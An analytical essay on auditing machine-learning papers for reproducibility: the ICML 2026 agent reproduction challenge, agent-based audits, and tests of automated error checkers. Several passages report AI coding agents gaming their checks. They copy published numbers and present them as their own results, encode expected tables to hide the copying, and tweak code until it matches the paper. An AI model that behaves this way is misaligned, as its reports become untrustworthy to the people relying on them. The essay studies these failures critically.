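Nobody can calculate a success rate from these 16 papers, because the participants chose what to study and the journal chose what to accept. The papers may still help show how much a verdict depends on the auditor. Two of them examine the same work on bilinear networks, and another two examine FACTER, a method for making recommendations fairer. If two teams reach different verdicts on the same paper, the difference must come from the auditors or the claims they tested. The FACTER studies are less useful for this because they share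 an author.

### Why the success rates differ

| Study | Papers or models | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues, with code | 7 papers | At least one completed experiment agrees | 86% |
| Raff | 255 papers | New code confirms at least 75% of the claims | 63.5% |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 18 papers | Working code and a usable dataset | 39% |
| Gundersen and colleagues, data only | 15 papers | At least one completed experiment agrees | 33% |
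| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 9 models | Robust gain over the starting model | 1 of 9 |
| Destefanis and colleagues | 101 papers | None of nine listed issues | 1 of 101 |

Much of the variation in reproduction rates comes from how success is defined. Gundersen and colleagues attempted 22 papers, and the same work yields several different rates. Half of the papers passed if partial successes count, and 27% if they don't. Only two papers (9%) pass under a version of Raff's rule that requires at least 75% of all the experiments in a paper to pass and counts unfinished ones as unconfirmed. Adding the eight excluded papers back into the total lowers the highest rate from 50% to 37%.

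Even studies that rerun released code can disagree widely. Gundersen and colleagues cite a study by Arvan, Pina and Parde that reproduced only two of eight language-processing papers (25%), all with open code and data. The comparable figure in Gundersen and colleagues' own study was six out of seven. A stricter standard could explain much of the gap, and so could chance, since the samples are so small.

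The choice of papers also affects the reproduction rate. Gundersen and colleagues took highly cited papers, which other researchers had presumably found useful, so their rate may be higher than for ordinary papers. Raff picked papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was building, and his experience with one method probably helped him with the next. Including older papers can lower the rate, since few authors released code before conferences began to encourage it.

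Whether a replication fails also depends on who attempts it and for how long. Raff couldn't replicate any of the papers he attempted on fairness or on Bayesian methods, which combine prior assumptions with data. He thought specialists might succeed, and didn't conclude that those fields were unsound. He worked on some papers for years, whereas Gundersen and colleagues stopped after 40 hours, which wasn't long enough to finish most papers even when the authors had released their code.

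## Conferences audited with coding agents

Checking 2,000 papers by hand at 40 hours each would take one person about 40 years. In 2026, several teams used coding agents (AI systems that read, write and run code with little supervision) to check large parts of a conference in weeks.

### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, held a competition from 15 July to 2 August to reproduce the main claims of the papers accepted at ICML 2026. Anyone with a coding agent could pick a paper and publish what the agent found. The competition offered $4,000 in computing credits as prizes (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026).

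For each paper, the organisers published a list of claims, typically about five, that a program had apparently extracted from the text. The lists seem to have changed during the competition, so some entrants noted which version they used, as in *Provenance and package boundary*.

Hugging Face's instructions for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a public logbook with one page per claim. The agent ran its experiments through a tool that recorded the commands, scripts, output and running time, and it had to publish its working files. If a paper had no code, the agent had to write its own. The challenge called all these attempts reproductions, although the ones with new code were replications.

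An automated judge then read each logbook and gave a verdict on every claim, under rules set by Hugging Face (2026).

| Verdict | What the logbook contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A full reproduction of the claim | 2 |
| Falsified | A full test that the claim fails | 2 |
| Toy | A reproduction on a reduced scale, such as a fraction of the data | 1 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 0 |

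Abid of Hugging Face reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (August 2026) that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. At least one claim was false or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers (11%). Results for many of the other claims were inconclusive because artifacts were missing or the agents had tested the claims only on a small scale.

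Abid also counts 35,908 claims, or 16 per paper, far more than the lists contained. The total probably includes a claim once for each time someone attempted it, since it comes to 5.3 per logbook.

The challenge found real errors. One paper had a flawed theorem about robustness. In another, the loss function in the code (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) differed from the one in the theory, so the experiments did not test what the theory described. Some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, and short experiments had missed them. Padding tokens, the filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch, distorted one evaluation. If a text has 60 real tokens and 40 padding tokens, a model that gets half of the real tokens and all of the padding right would score 70% if the code counts both, when the correct score is 50%. By the time Abid wrote the report, several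 authors had confirmed findings about their papers and begun making corrections.

Auditors also made mistakes. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one falsification after noticing that it compared running times in different units. A script that compares only the numbers will find a thousandfold difference between 2 seconds and 2,000 milliseconds. An auditor who finds a gap of almost exactly 60 or 1,000 times should check the units first.

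### What the points rewarded

Entrants earned two points whether they confirmed or refuted a paper, which was sensible because it gave them no reason to prefer either verdict. But "inconclusive" earned no points, which encouraged them to avoid that verdict and look for claims they could settle with little effort.

*Falsification logbook*, an extreme example, marks all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning in language models as falsified after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables and figures. The agent didn't run any models. According to the logbook, one "39.7%" drop in accuracy was a drop of 39.7 percentage points, from about 66% to 26%, which is a relative fall of 60%. Correcting this mistake makes the models' decline look worse, which if anything helps the paper's argument. The falsification earned the same reward as one that needed a week of training.

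*Reproduction logbook* uses a simple check to test a claim that rewarding a model for its reasoning steps reduces shortcuts and improves its reasoning. In a released table for hard, unfamiliar problems, the shortcut rate fell from 46% to 38% or 25%, depending on the version. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 tries also fell, from 42.8% to 3.1% or 0.7%. The claim of improved reasoning is therefore wrong, at least on those problems.

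The points are also a poor measure of how hard an entrant looked for a counterexample. A reader replying to a post by ProCreations, who came second, rebuilt the leaderboard from public files and found 405 claims that the same judge, the language model GLM-5.2, had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. For 142 of ProCreations' 267 falsifications, another entrant had a "verified" on a claim with exactly the same wording.

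One of the disputed claims is a corollary that covers values of a setting up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 and found that the corollary fails there. Another entrant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, where it holds, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each had evidence for its verdict. But a single sound counterexample refutes a claim about every case, so the falsification should stand. Counting this paper as having "conflicting results" makes the question look more open than it is.

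Some falsifications apply to the organisers' wording of a claim, not the paper's. *Reproducibility logbook* marks a claim as falsified because the formula on the organisers' list differs from the one in the paper's main theorem. The mistake is in the list, but it counts against the paper in the totals.

Another entrant, prarabdhmisra, gave instructions to an agent working on one of ICML's outstanding papers. The listed claim was that the number of steps a method needs grows at most in proportion to d, the dimension of the data, apart from logarithmic factors. The entrant thought this misquoted the paper and told the agent to measure whether the number of steps grew with d, and to report the claim as false if it didn't grow at all. But "at most in proportion to d" is an upper limit, so a number that doesn't grow satisfies it. In the same instructions, the entrant made this point about a related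 claim and told the agent to count slow growth as verification. By the next day, the judge had marked the claim about d falsified, for two points.

These instructions also rank the remaining work by the points it could earn, and mention a program the entrant used to predict the judge's verdicts. One claim had scored zero, probably because the logbook had no page for it, although the agent had already written the test and saved the results. Trying to please the judge also improved the work. After the judge objected that an experiment tested only one component of the method, the entrant told the agent to test the whole method. The entrant's list of what the judge liked included confidence intervals and controls that should fail, which are good practice anyway.

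Small-scale runs also make the totals harder to interpret. PipeSD is a system for splitting a language model's work between a local device and the cloud. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a different model on ten maths problems, twice each, reported 70% accuracy, and expected four points for toy reproductions. The experiment doesn't show whether PipeSD works. Toy verdicts don't count towards the 51%, but they make it look as if someone has tested the paper's claims on a small scale. A "verified" verdict can also mean less than it seems to, because the rules let entrants replace a commercial model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, as long as they documented the swap.

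Totals that count a paper if at least one of its claims is flagged are very sensitive to occasional errors. The average paper had three logbooks with about five claims each, so the judge had about 15 chances to be wrong. If its errors were independent and it marked just 2% of sound claims as falsified, 26% of sound papers (1 − 0.98^15) would have at least one claim marked falsified. That is more than the 23% Abid reports. Nobody has shown that the judge's error rate was 2%, and the same effect inflates the 51%. I would put more weight on the individual errors that authors confirmed than on either percentage.

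### Other counts from ICML and NeurIPS

SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited the 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation, fewer than 1% of submissions. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, SAI's agents finished auditing 105 of them. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight.

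程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, and describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce. This overstates the problem, because the agents may have reproduced up to 40% of the claims in those papers, and SAI's score counts an experiment that never ran as a claim not reproduced. Excluding experiments that the agents didn't run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for raised the median score from 28–30% to 42–50%.

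Hardware is an obstacle to rerunning these papers in full. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost a median of about $8,900 per paper at Google Cloud's public prices. The estimate was over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one.

Some problems could be found without much computing power. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of the base model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% trained, about eight times as many. The authors may have uploaded a different version, but the released model still doesn't match the paper's description. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can rerun those experiments exactly.

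In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure from the same conference. They started with 742 ICML spotlight papers, found 241 that had code and weren't purely theoretical, and drew 50 at random. They dropped 14 because of missing artifacts, heavy computing needs or dependence on closed models. Five people, working separately and allowed to use coding agents, tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the main tables of the other 36.

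| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published score fits the new ones, which vary little | 701 | 47.9% |
| Published score fits the new ones, which vary a lot | 328 | 22.4% |
| Published score doesn't fit | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, broken code or software conflicts | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too little computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The first two rows add up to 70.3%. A published score "fits" if it lies within about three standard deviations of the average of the five new scores, or within 1% of that average, whichever range is wider. The five seeds of the animal program averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.74 points, so any published score from 81.8% to 86.2% would fit. Methods whose scores vary more get a wider range, so their published scores fit more easily, which makes 47.9% the safer figure to quote.

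The gap between SAI's result and this one is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues counted single results instead of whole papers and excluded most of the papers that would have been hardest to run. They also tested only each paper's own methods, so a paper that beat a badly tuned baseline would still score well.

When a paper and its code contradicted each other, the ReproBridge team followed the paper and recorded the contradiction. So some of the 183 scores that didn't match may come from papers whose released code does produce the published number, but by a method the paper doesn't describe.

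In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agent to compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, and rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most involved incomplete code or a mismatch between the description and the code. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced, though some of the missing code may have been hard to find rather than absent.

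In ReproBridge, Wang and colleagues had four AI models attempt the 1,029 results that people had already reproduced. With only the released files, the models succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, so one failed attempt by an agent is weak evidence against a paper.

Many of these failures came from details missing from the release. An agent prepared a better package for each paper, with repaired code, a working software environment, a script for each experiment and a guide to the choices it had made. The success rate then rose to 92.6%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9. Authors could supply most of the package themselves, since they had to work out the same details to get their results.

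### Audits that involve the authors

STAI-X 2026, a much smaller conference, asked its authors for these details before the audit began. Dong and colleagues designed the process, and the conference wouldn't publish a paper in its proceedings until the authors had resolved every issue.

In the first stage, authors filled in one row of a checklist for each experimental figure or table in the main text. Each row listed the script, the command to run, the expected output, the running time and how closely a rerun should match. Authors also said whether the released files could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each figure or table. A second agent reviewed the findings and decided whether the authors needed to act. A person had to approve each request before it appeared on GitHub as an issue (a discussion thread).

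The audit covered 36 papers with 74 figures and 59 tables.

| Result of the check | No action needed | Authors asked to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code produced new output | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| The check failed | 68 | 17 | 85 |

A failed check usually needed no action because the authors had already explained the limitation or because the experiment was too long for the audit. The agents spent only 6.34 hours running code, less than three minutes per figure or table. One experiment would have taken five hours to run in full, but the agent could see without running it that the core code was missing, and asked for it.

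The three successful checks that led to requests produced output that was incomplete or didn't match the paper. The constructed example of the missing square root is a case of this kind.

The 20 issues came from ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. In the second stage, all ten teams updated their code and two also revised their manuscripts. The agent checked the replies and recommended closing 15 issues. Reviewers closed two more without asking for anything else, and the last three after further clarification.

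An issue could be closed once the reviewers had nothing more to ask, even if nobody had reproduced the result. The agent recommended closing 15 issues. It had successfully run the code for nine of them, though a run could be a reduced version of the experiment. For the other six, it had only confirmed that the missing code was now there. In another case, a reviewer accepted that a figure of running times could be redrawn from the authors' saved measurements, although nobody had repeated all the timings.

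The closed issues also exclude the 68 failed checks that needed no action. It is fair to the authors to accept a good reason for not rerunning an experiment, such as private patient data, but readers still have only the authors' word for the result. All issues could therefore be closed even if most of the conference's figures and tables had never been reproduced.

MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, used a similar exchange. Dong and colleagues report that an agent raised problems, the authors fixed or explained them, and the agent checked their responses. For some papers, the agent read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. This is a reasonable compromise when training is expensive, although reading logs can't rule out data leakage.

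### How checklists steer agents

To find out how much the authors' answers affected the agents, Dong and colleagues repeated the first-stage audit on the ten papers that had received issues. They ran it three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. Each run covered the same 39 figures and tables.

| Run | Requests with completed checklists | Requests with blank checklists |
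|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 |

Overall, the agents called for author action in 58% of cases with a completed checklist and 72% with a blank one. The difference doesn't show which setting was more accurate, because no one had independently established which requests were justified. Fewer requests could mean fewer false alarms or more missed errors, and the individual cases include examples of both benefit and harm.

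In one case, the authors had listed a script for computing a figure from saved predictions, but the script was missing. All three agents with the checklist noticed and asked for it, and the authors' promise gave them a reason to insist. One agent without the checklist also noticed, but decided that the figure was an extra analysis and did not ask for the script.

The checklist for another paper included instructions to assemble a table from saved results. The three agents given this checklist did only that. An agent given a blank checklist had no instructions to follow, so it traced the numbers back to the datasets and then to the code that had generated them. The recalculated table matched the paper, but the code used a different threshold from the one the paper described. The other agents could not have found this by following the checklist, though the authors probably meant the instructions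 only to be helpful.

The experiment may understate the problem because it included only papers in which an audit with completed checklists had already found an issue. If a checklist had caused the agent to miss the only error in a paper, that paper wouldn't have been among the ten.

Authors could also exploit this influence. Dong and colleagues cite a test of a different system, which checked authors' NeurIPS checklist answers against their manuscripts. Rewriting the explanations in those answers made the system's assessments more favourable, although the manuscripts hadn't changed.

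Conferences could combine the two settings. An agent would first inspect the paper and code without the checklist, then read the authors' checklist answers and drop any complaint those answers explain. That way, the authors' directions wouldn't influence where the agent looks first. This would take more computing, and it would still miss some problems, since the agents' judgements also varied between runs with identical instructions.

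## Tests of how accurate automated checkers are

When agents audited whole conferences, nobody knew in advance which claims were wrong, so nobody could count the errors the agents missed or invented. Counting them requires papers with known errors, which researchers get by planting errors themselves or by collecting errors that other people have found.

Two figures describe a checker's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags. If a paper contains ten errors and a checker flags eight passages, six of them correctly, the checker's precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Flagging more passages can raise recall but usually lowers precision, so it helps to know both, but many published tests report only recall.

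### Counting mistakes in 2,500 papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The checker read only the PDF. One model listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and a table, and a second model removed those it classified as false positives. This left an average of 4.66 flagged mistakes per paper. The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers.

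To measure precision, members of the team examined all 316 flags the checker raised in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To measure recall, they took five of their own papers, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found an average of 60% of these 90 mistakes over three runs.

These figures give a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper contains. Of the 4.66 flagged mistakes, about 3.88 (4.66 × 0.832) should be real. If those are 60% of all the mistakes in the paper, the total is about 6.5 (3.88/0.60).

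The estimate is uncertain because neither rate was measured on typical papers. The team drew the 60 papers only from the roughly 27% of the sample in which the checker had flagged a potentially serious mistake. Nobody measured precision in the other 73%. If only 60% of the flags in those papers were real, the estimate would fall to about 5.2.

The recall figure comes from planted mistakes in five papers. Natural mistakes may be harder to find, since the authors and reviewers have already overlooked them. The estimate rises to 9.7 if the checker finds only 40% of natural mistakes and falls to 4.8 if it finds 80%.

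Most of the mistakes are minor. Bianchi and colleagues call a mistake substantive if it could change some of the results, alter how readers interpret them, or cause confusion that isn't obvious. The checker flagged at least one such mistake in 23.8% of ICLR papers, 30.8% of NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the journal's papers. People classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive. The checker classed 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86, and treated the remaining 24 of the 86 as minor.

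Even the substantive mistakes vary widely in severity. In one paper, a faulty step in a proof invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Another paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million, which misleads readers but probably doesn't affect the experiments. Because of this variation, none of these counts measures how often a paper's conclusions fail.

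Some false flags came from converting the PDF to text. One paper correctly gave a rate of 1/√n, but the conversion dropped the root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting 1/n as a mistake. A reader can dismiss such a flag in seconds by opening the PDF.

The number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. But the published precision covers all years together, so part of the rise could come from changes in layout or notation that cause more false flags.

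### Planted errors

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer checkers. One was OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the University of Chicago. It can run on OpenAI's models but isn't an OpenAI product. It reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of the definitions and claims. This helps it detect, for example, when a symbol's meaning has changed since an earlier passage.

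The team planted errors in papers from eight fields, including machine learning, genomics and econometrics. The table shows how many of the errors GPT-5.5 found in 24 of the papers, first with a single instruction to review the whole paper and then as part of OpenAIReview.

| Type of planted error | Single instruction | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
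| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

OpenAIReview missed more than half of the small changes, which matter to auditors because they look just like miscopied results. Its true recall may be a little higher, because the test counts a harmless change as a missed error when a checker rightly ignores it. A language model wrote the errors, and when the team examined 40 by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. The doubtful ones were mostly altered numbers and altered claims about results.

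Automated checkers find more numerical errors when they can run calculations. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code wrote short programs to check the numbers in astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the planted numerical errors. On machine-learning papers, the two best systems found 76.7% and 81.1% of all planted errors, a difference that could be due to chance.

Different models miss different errors, so combining them raises recall. Six models running OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Unlike a contradiction, a deletion may leave nothing in the text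 for a checker to notice. The same problem would arise with a machine-learning paper that reports the best of ten runs and doesn't mention the other nine.

Combining models also combines their false alarms, and neither study measured precision. The nearest substitute is votes from users of a public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on a different model. They liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by likely reason and labelled 109 as false alarms and 63 as correct points that the author had dismissed. These votes can't establish precision, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and sometimes disliked correct ones.

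How researchers phrase the task also affects recall. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test in which systems wrote ordinary reviews of 115 papers, each with one planted error. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. In some of the failures, the system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review. An auditor should therefore ask a checker to find errors rather than write a review.

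Planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 real errors in equations and proofs from 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, and reports that a single request to a language model would have caught more than half of them. This is encouraging, but errors that nobody has noticed yet could be harder to catch, because somebody had already found these and thought them serious enough to act on. The models' training data may also have included text about some of the retractions.

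### Reading the code without running it

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that people reported on GitHub while trying to use a paper's code, rather than planted errors. It contains 7,553 such problems from 1,149 papers at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. If a paper's authors had since closed a report, the team restored the code to its state just before the report. An agent then read the paper and the code, without running anything or going online, and listed the problems it expected users to meet, most likely first. A language model compared the first ten problems on each list with the reports, which had been hidden from the agent.

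The best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. These are its results on the 280 ICLR papers:

| Measure | Exact matches only | Related matches too |
|---|---|---|
| Reported problems found | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Papers with at least one problem found | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Papers with every problem found | 34.8% | 65.6% |

The lowest and highest figures, 25.4% and 89.7%, come from the same lists of findings. Suppose users have reported four problems with a paper, which is about average, and one is that the large model's weights are missing. The agent reports that the small model's weights are missing, and its other findings match nothing. The paper counts towards the 89.7% because that finding is a related match. But the agent scores zero out of four towards the 25.4%, because it identified none of the problems exactly.

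A related match is still useful because an auditor can use it to find the part of the code to check. But some matches will occur by chance, since missing files and unclear instructions are common and the agent has ten guesses. Comparing the agent's findings with the problems reported for a different paper would show how often this happens.

Li and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 3.5% for the best agent. They ran the agent on corrected code for 150 problems that the papers' authors had clearly fixed, and counted a false positive only if the agent still reported the fixed problem. An agent could invent ten other problems for every paper and still have a false-positive rate of 0%, so a rate of 3.5% doesn't imply a precision of 96.5%. The rates for the four agents, from 1.4% to 3.5%, are consistent with counts of between two and five papers out of 143, so the differences between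 them mean little.

A manual check gives more information about precision. The team examined 89 ICLR papers for which users had reported only one problem and the agent's top finding was a different one. In all 89, they found concrete evidence of a plausible problem. Users often report only the first obstacle they meet, so a finding that matches no report can still be right.

However, only three of those 89 findings concerned a mismatch between the paper's procedure and the code. Most of the others were about incomplete instructions, missing files or missing software, which can stop someone from running the code but don't show that a result is wrong. The agent also did worse on reported problems where the code runs normally but gives a wrong number. These problems matter most for checking a published claim, and finding them often requires running the code. The test also doesn't show how an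 agent would treat a sound release, because every paper in it had at least one reported problem.

### Running the code or copying the answer

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the code and data from 54 papers and asked them 221 questions about the results. For 211 of the questions, people had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. The other ten could not be answered because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so.

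Claude Code answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and Codex 62.1%, with an older model than in ReproRepo. Codex often failed to get the code running, for instance when a script contained a file path from the authors' computer. If a paper counts as correct only when every answer about it is correct, the scores fall to 78.0% and 35.8%. These figures measure the agents' performance, not how much social science is reproducible, since the team had left out papers whose code didn't work.

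The team then repeated the test with the paper among the files. In a third version, they also told the agents to try other defensible analyses and select the results closest to the paper's. The table shows how often the agents recognised the ten impossible questions.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
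| The same, with the request to match the paper | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents got these questions wrong, they tended to present the paper's number as their own result. The percentages cover only 30 attempts per agent, ten questions in three runs each. Alizadeh and colleagues say the request to match the paper lowered Claude Code's score from 100% to 70%. But its score was already 63.3% with the paper alone, so the request did no visible further harm. The request did lower Codex's score, from 27 correct responses out of 30 to 18.

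Copying also makes the other scores harder to trust. Claude Code's overall accuracy rose slightly, to 94.5%, when the paper was available. But a copied number is correct whenever the published number is, so readers can't tell from the score whether the agent ran the analysis. Results on an older benchmark, CORE-Bench, raise the same doubt. Both agents scored 100% on its social science questions when they could see the papers' titles and authors, but 88.9% and 76.5% when the team removed that information.

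*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an agent with safeguards against copying. Artisan receives a table with the digits replaced by question marks and must write a script that fills them in from the released files. A program runs the script and reports to the agent which numbers are right, without revealing the correct values of the others. Once all the numbers are right, a language model reads the script and rejects it if it only copies the answers.

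In the test, Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers. A person had already reproduced all 60 at least in part. For 20 of the 44, Artisan started from saved raw data and skipped the slowest steps, which checks the analysis but not the experiment that produced the data.

Without the model that reads the scripts, the number of copied tables rose from two to 21. Baek and Pradel classified 30 copied scripts to see how the agents had done it:

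| Source of the copied numbers | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Results saved among the released files | 12 |
| Output saved in the authors' notebooks | 7 |
| The table in the paper's PDF | 7 |
| Other passages in the paper | 3 |
| A preprint that the agent found online | 1 |

During development, one agent encoded the expected table so that the numbers wouldn't appear openly in its script. Hiding a table is clearly not enough. The model that reads the scripts caught 27 of the 30 copied ones and wrongly flagged two of 60 genuine ones as copied.

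Rewarding an agent for matching the paper can also hide a fault. One paper reported p-values (measures of how easily chance could produce a result) adjusted for the number of tests, but its released code saved the unadjusted values. When Artisan's first script didn't match the paper, the agent added the adjustment and got the published numbers. This counted as a success, but an auditor would want to know that the released code doesn't produce the table.

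With Artisan's help, Baek and Pradel found 20 inconsistencies between papers and their released files, but that fault wasn't among them. The inconsistencies were in 13 of the 23 papers, all of which had already earned a badge for reusable artifacts. In nine cases, the released files differed from the ones used for the paper. Five were copying mistakes, four were rounding errors and two were faults in the released code or data. Baek and Pradel reported all but the rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of the 16. A person still had to decide each time whether the paper or the artifact was wrong.

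ArtifactCopilot automates the award of such badges. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as functional if it runs and its output supports something in the paper. People judged 34 of 60 artifacts functional. ArtifactCopilot recognised an average of 24 of the 34 in each run, a recall of 70.6%, and its precision was 98.6%. A positive verdict is therefore good evidence that the code works, but a negative verdict is not good evidence that it doesn't. In several cases ArtifactCopilot tried one documented way of running the code, failed and stopped, while Codex tried another and succeeded.

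ArtifactCopilot's verdicts also varied between runs. There were four possible verdicts, including no badge and a higher badge for reusable artifacts, and only 32 of the 60 artifacts received the same one in all three runs. On average, the tool's verdicts matched people's 70.6% of the time.

The human verdicts are a less certain ground truth than planted errors. When two members of the team independently judged 24 other artifacts under a draft of their rules, they agreed on the badge 54.2% of the time. They agreed much more often after clarifying the rules, but ArtifactCopilot follows the same rules, so other reviewers might agree with it less. Ground truth can also contain mistakes. *PaperRepro* (2026) had to correct problems in *REPRO-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents can judge the reproducibility of social science papers.

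*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (May 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to reproduce social science findings with different amounts of AI help. Teams with an AI assistant did better than teams led by the AI, but no better than teams working without it. The result may not hold for newer coding agents.

### Better explanations for the same paper

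*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant based on GPT-4 that NeurIPS authors could use before submitting. The assistant read the paper, one answer from the reproducibility checklist and the author's explanation of that answer. It then gave advice and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors tried it on 234 papers, and only they saw the results.

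Over 70% of the authors who answered a survey afterwards found the assistant useful, though this doesn't show that it was accurate. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict.

This assistant, which Dong and colleagues cite, became more lenient towards unchanged papers after a language model rewrote the explanations. It also didn't follow links, a weakness that authors could exploit. If an explanation claimed that an online repository contained the full code, the assistant couldn't check whether the repository was empty.

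## How reliable public reviews are, and what publishing them costs

NeurIPS has twice measured how often two committees agree about the same paper, which is simpler than measuring how accurate their decisions are. Researchers can measure an automated checker's accuracy by planting errors in papers, but this doesn't work for a conference because nobody knows for certain which papers it ought to accept.

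### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the program chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran this experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated it on a larger scale, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Authors answered each committee separately. In 2021 the reviewers didn't know that a second committee existed.

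| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances that the other committee contradicted | 49.4% | 50.6% |

(Cortes and Lawrence print the 2014 rate of disagreement as 25.0%, but 43 out of 166 is 25.9%.)

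The last row means that about half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun its reviewing with new committees. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

Rejections look more repeatable than acceptances, mostly because the acceptance rate is low. In 2021, only 14.9% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other. If decisions were random, the second committee would contradict 77.3% of acceptances and 22.7% of rejections. The real committees' rates were about a third lower in both cases.

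The 23.0% disagreement rate also counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, so the committees could not disagree about them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and gets 26.6%. But the experiment itself probably caused some disagreement. Some authors told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy.

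Many of the split decisions were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and their supervisors about the 203 papers and got answers on 99. In 48% of the answers, respondents called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

The most important cases for an auditor are those where one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work. The team doesn't say how many there were. NeurIPS eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after judging that each had a fatal flaw. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper has no serious error. Anyone can look for more examples, because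 both sets of reviews are public for every paper in the 2021 experiment that NeurIPS accepted.

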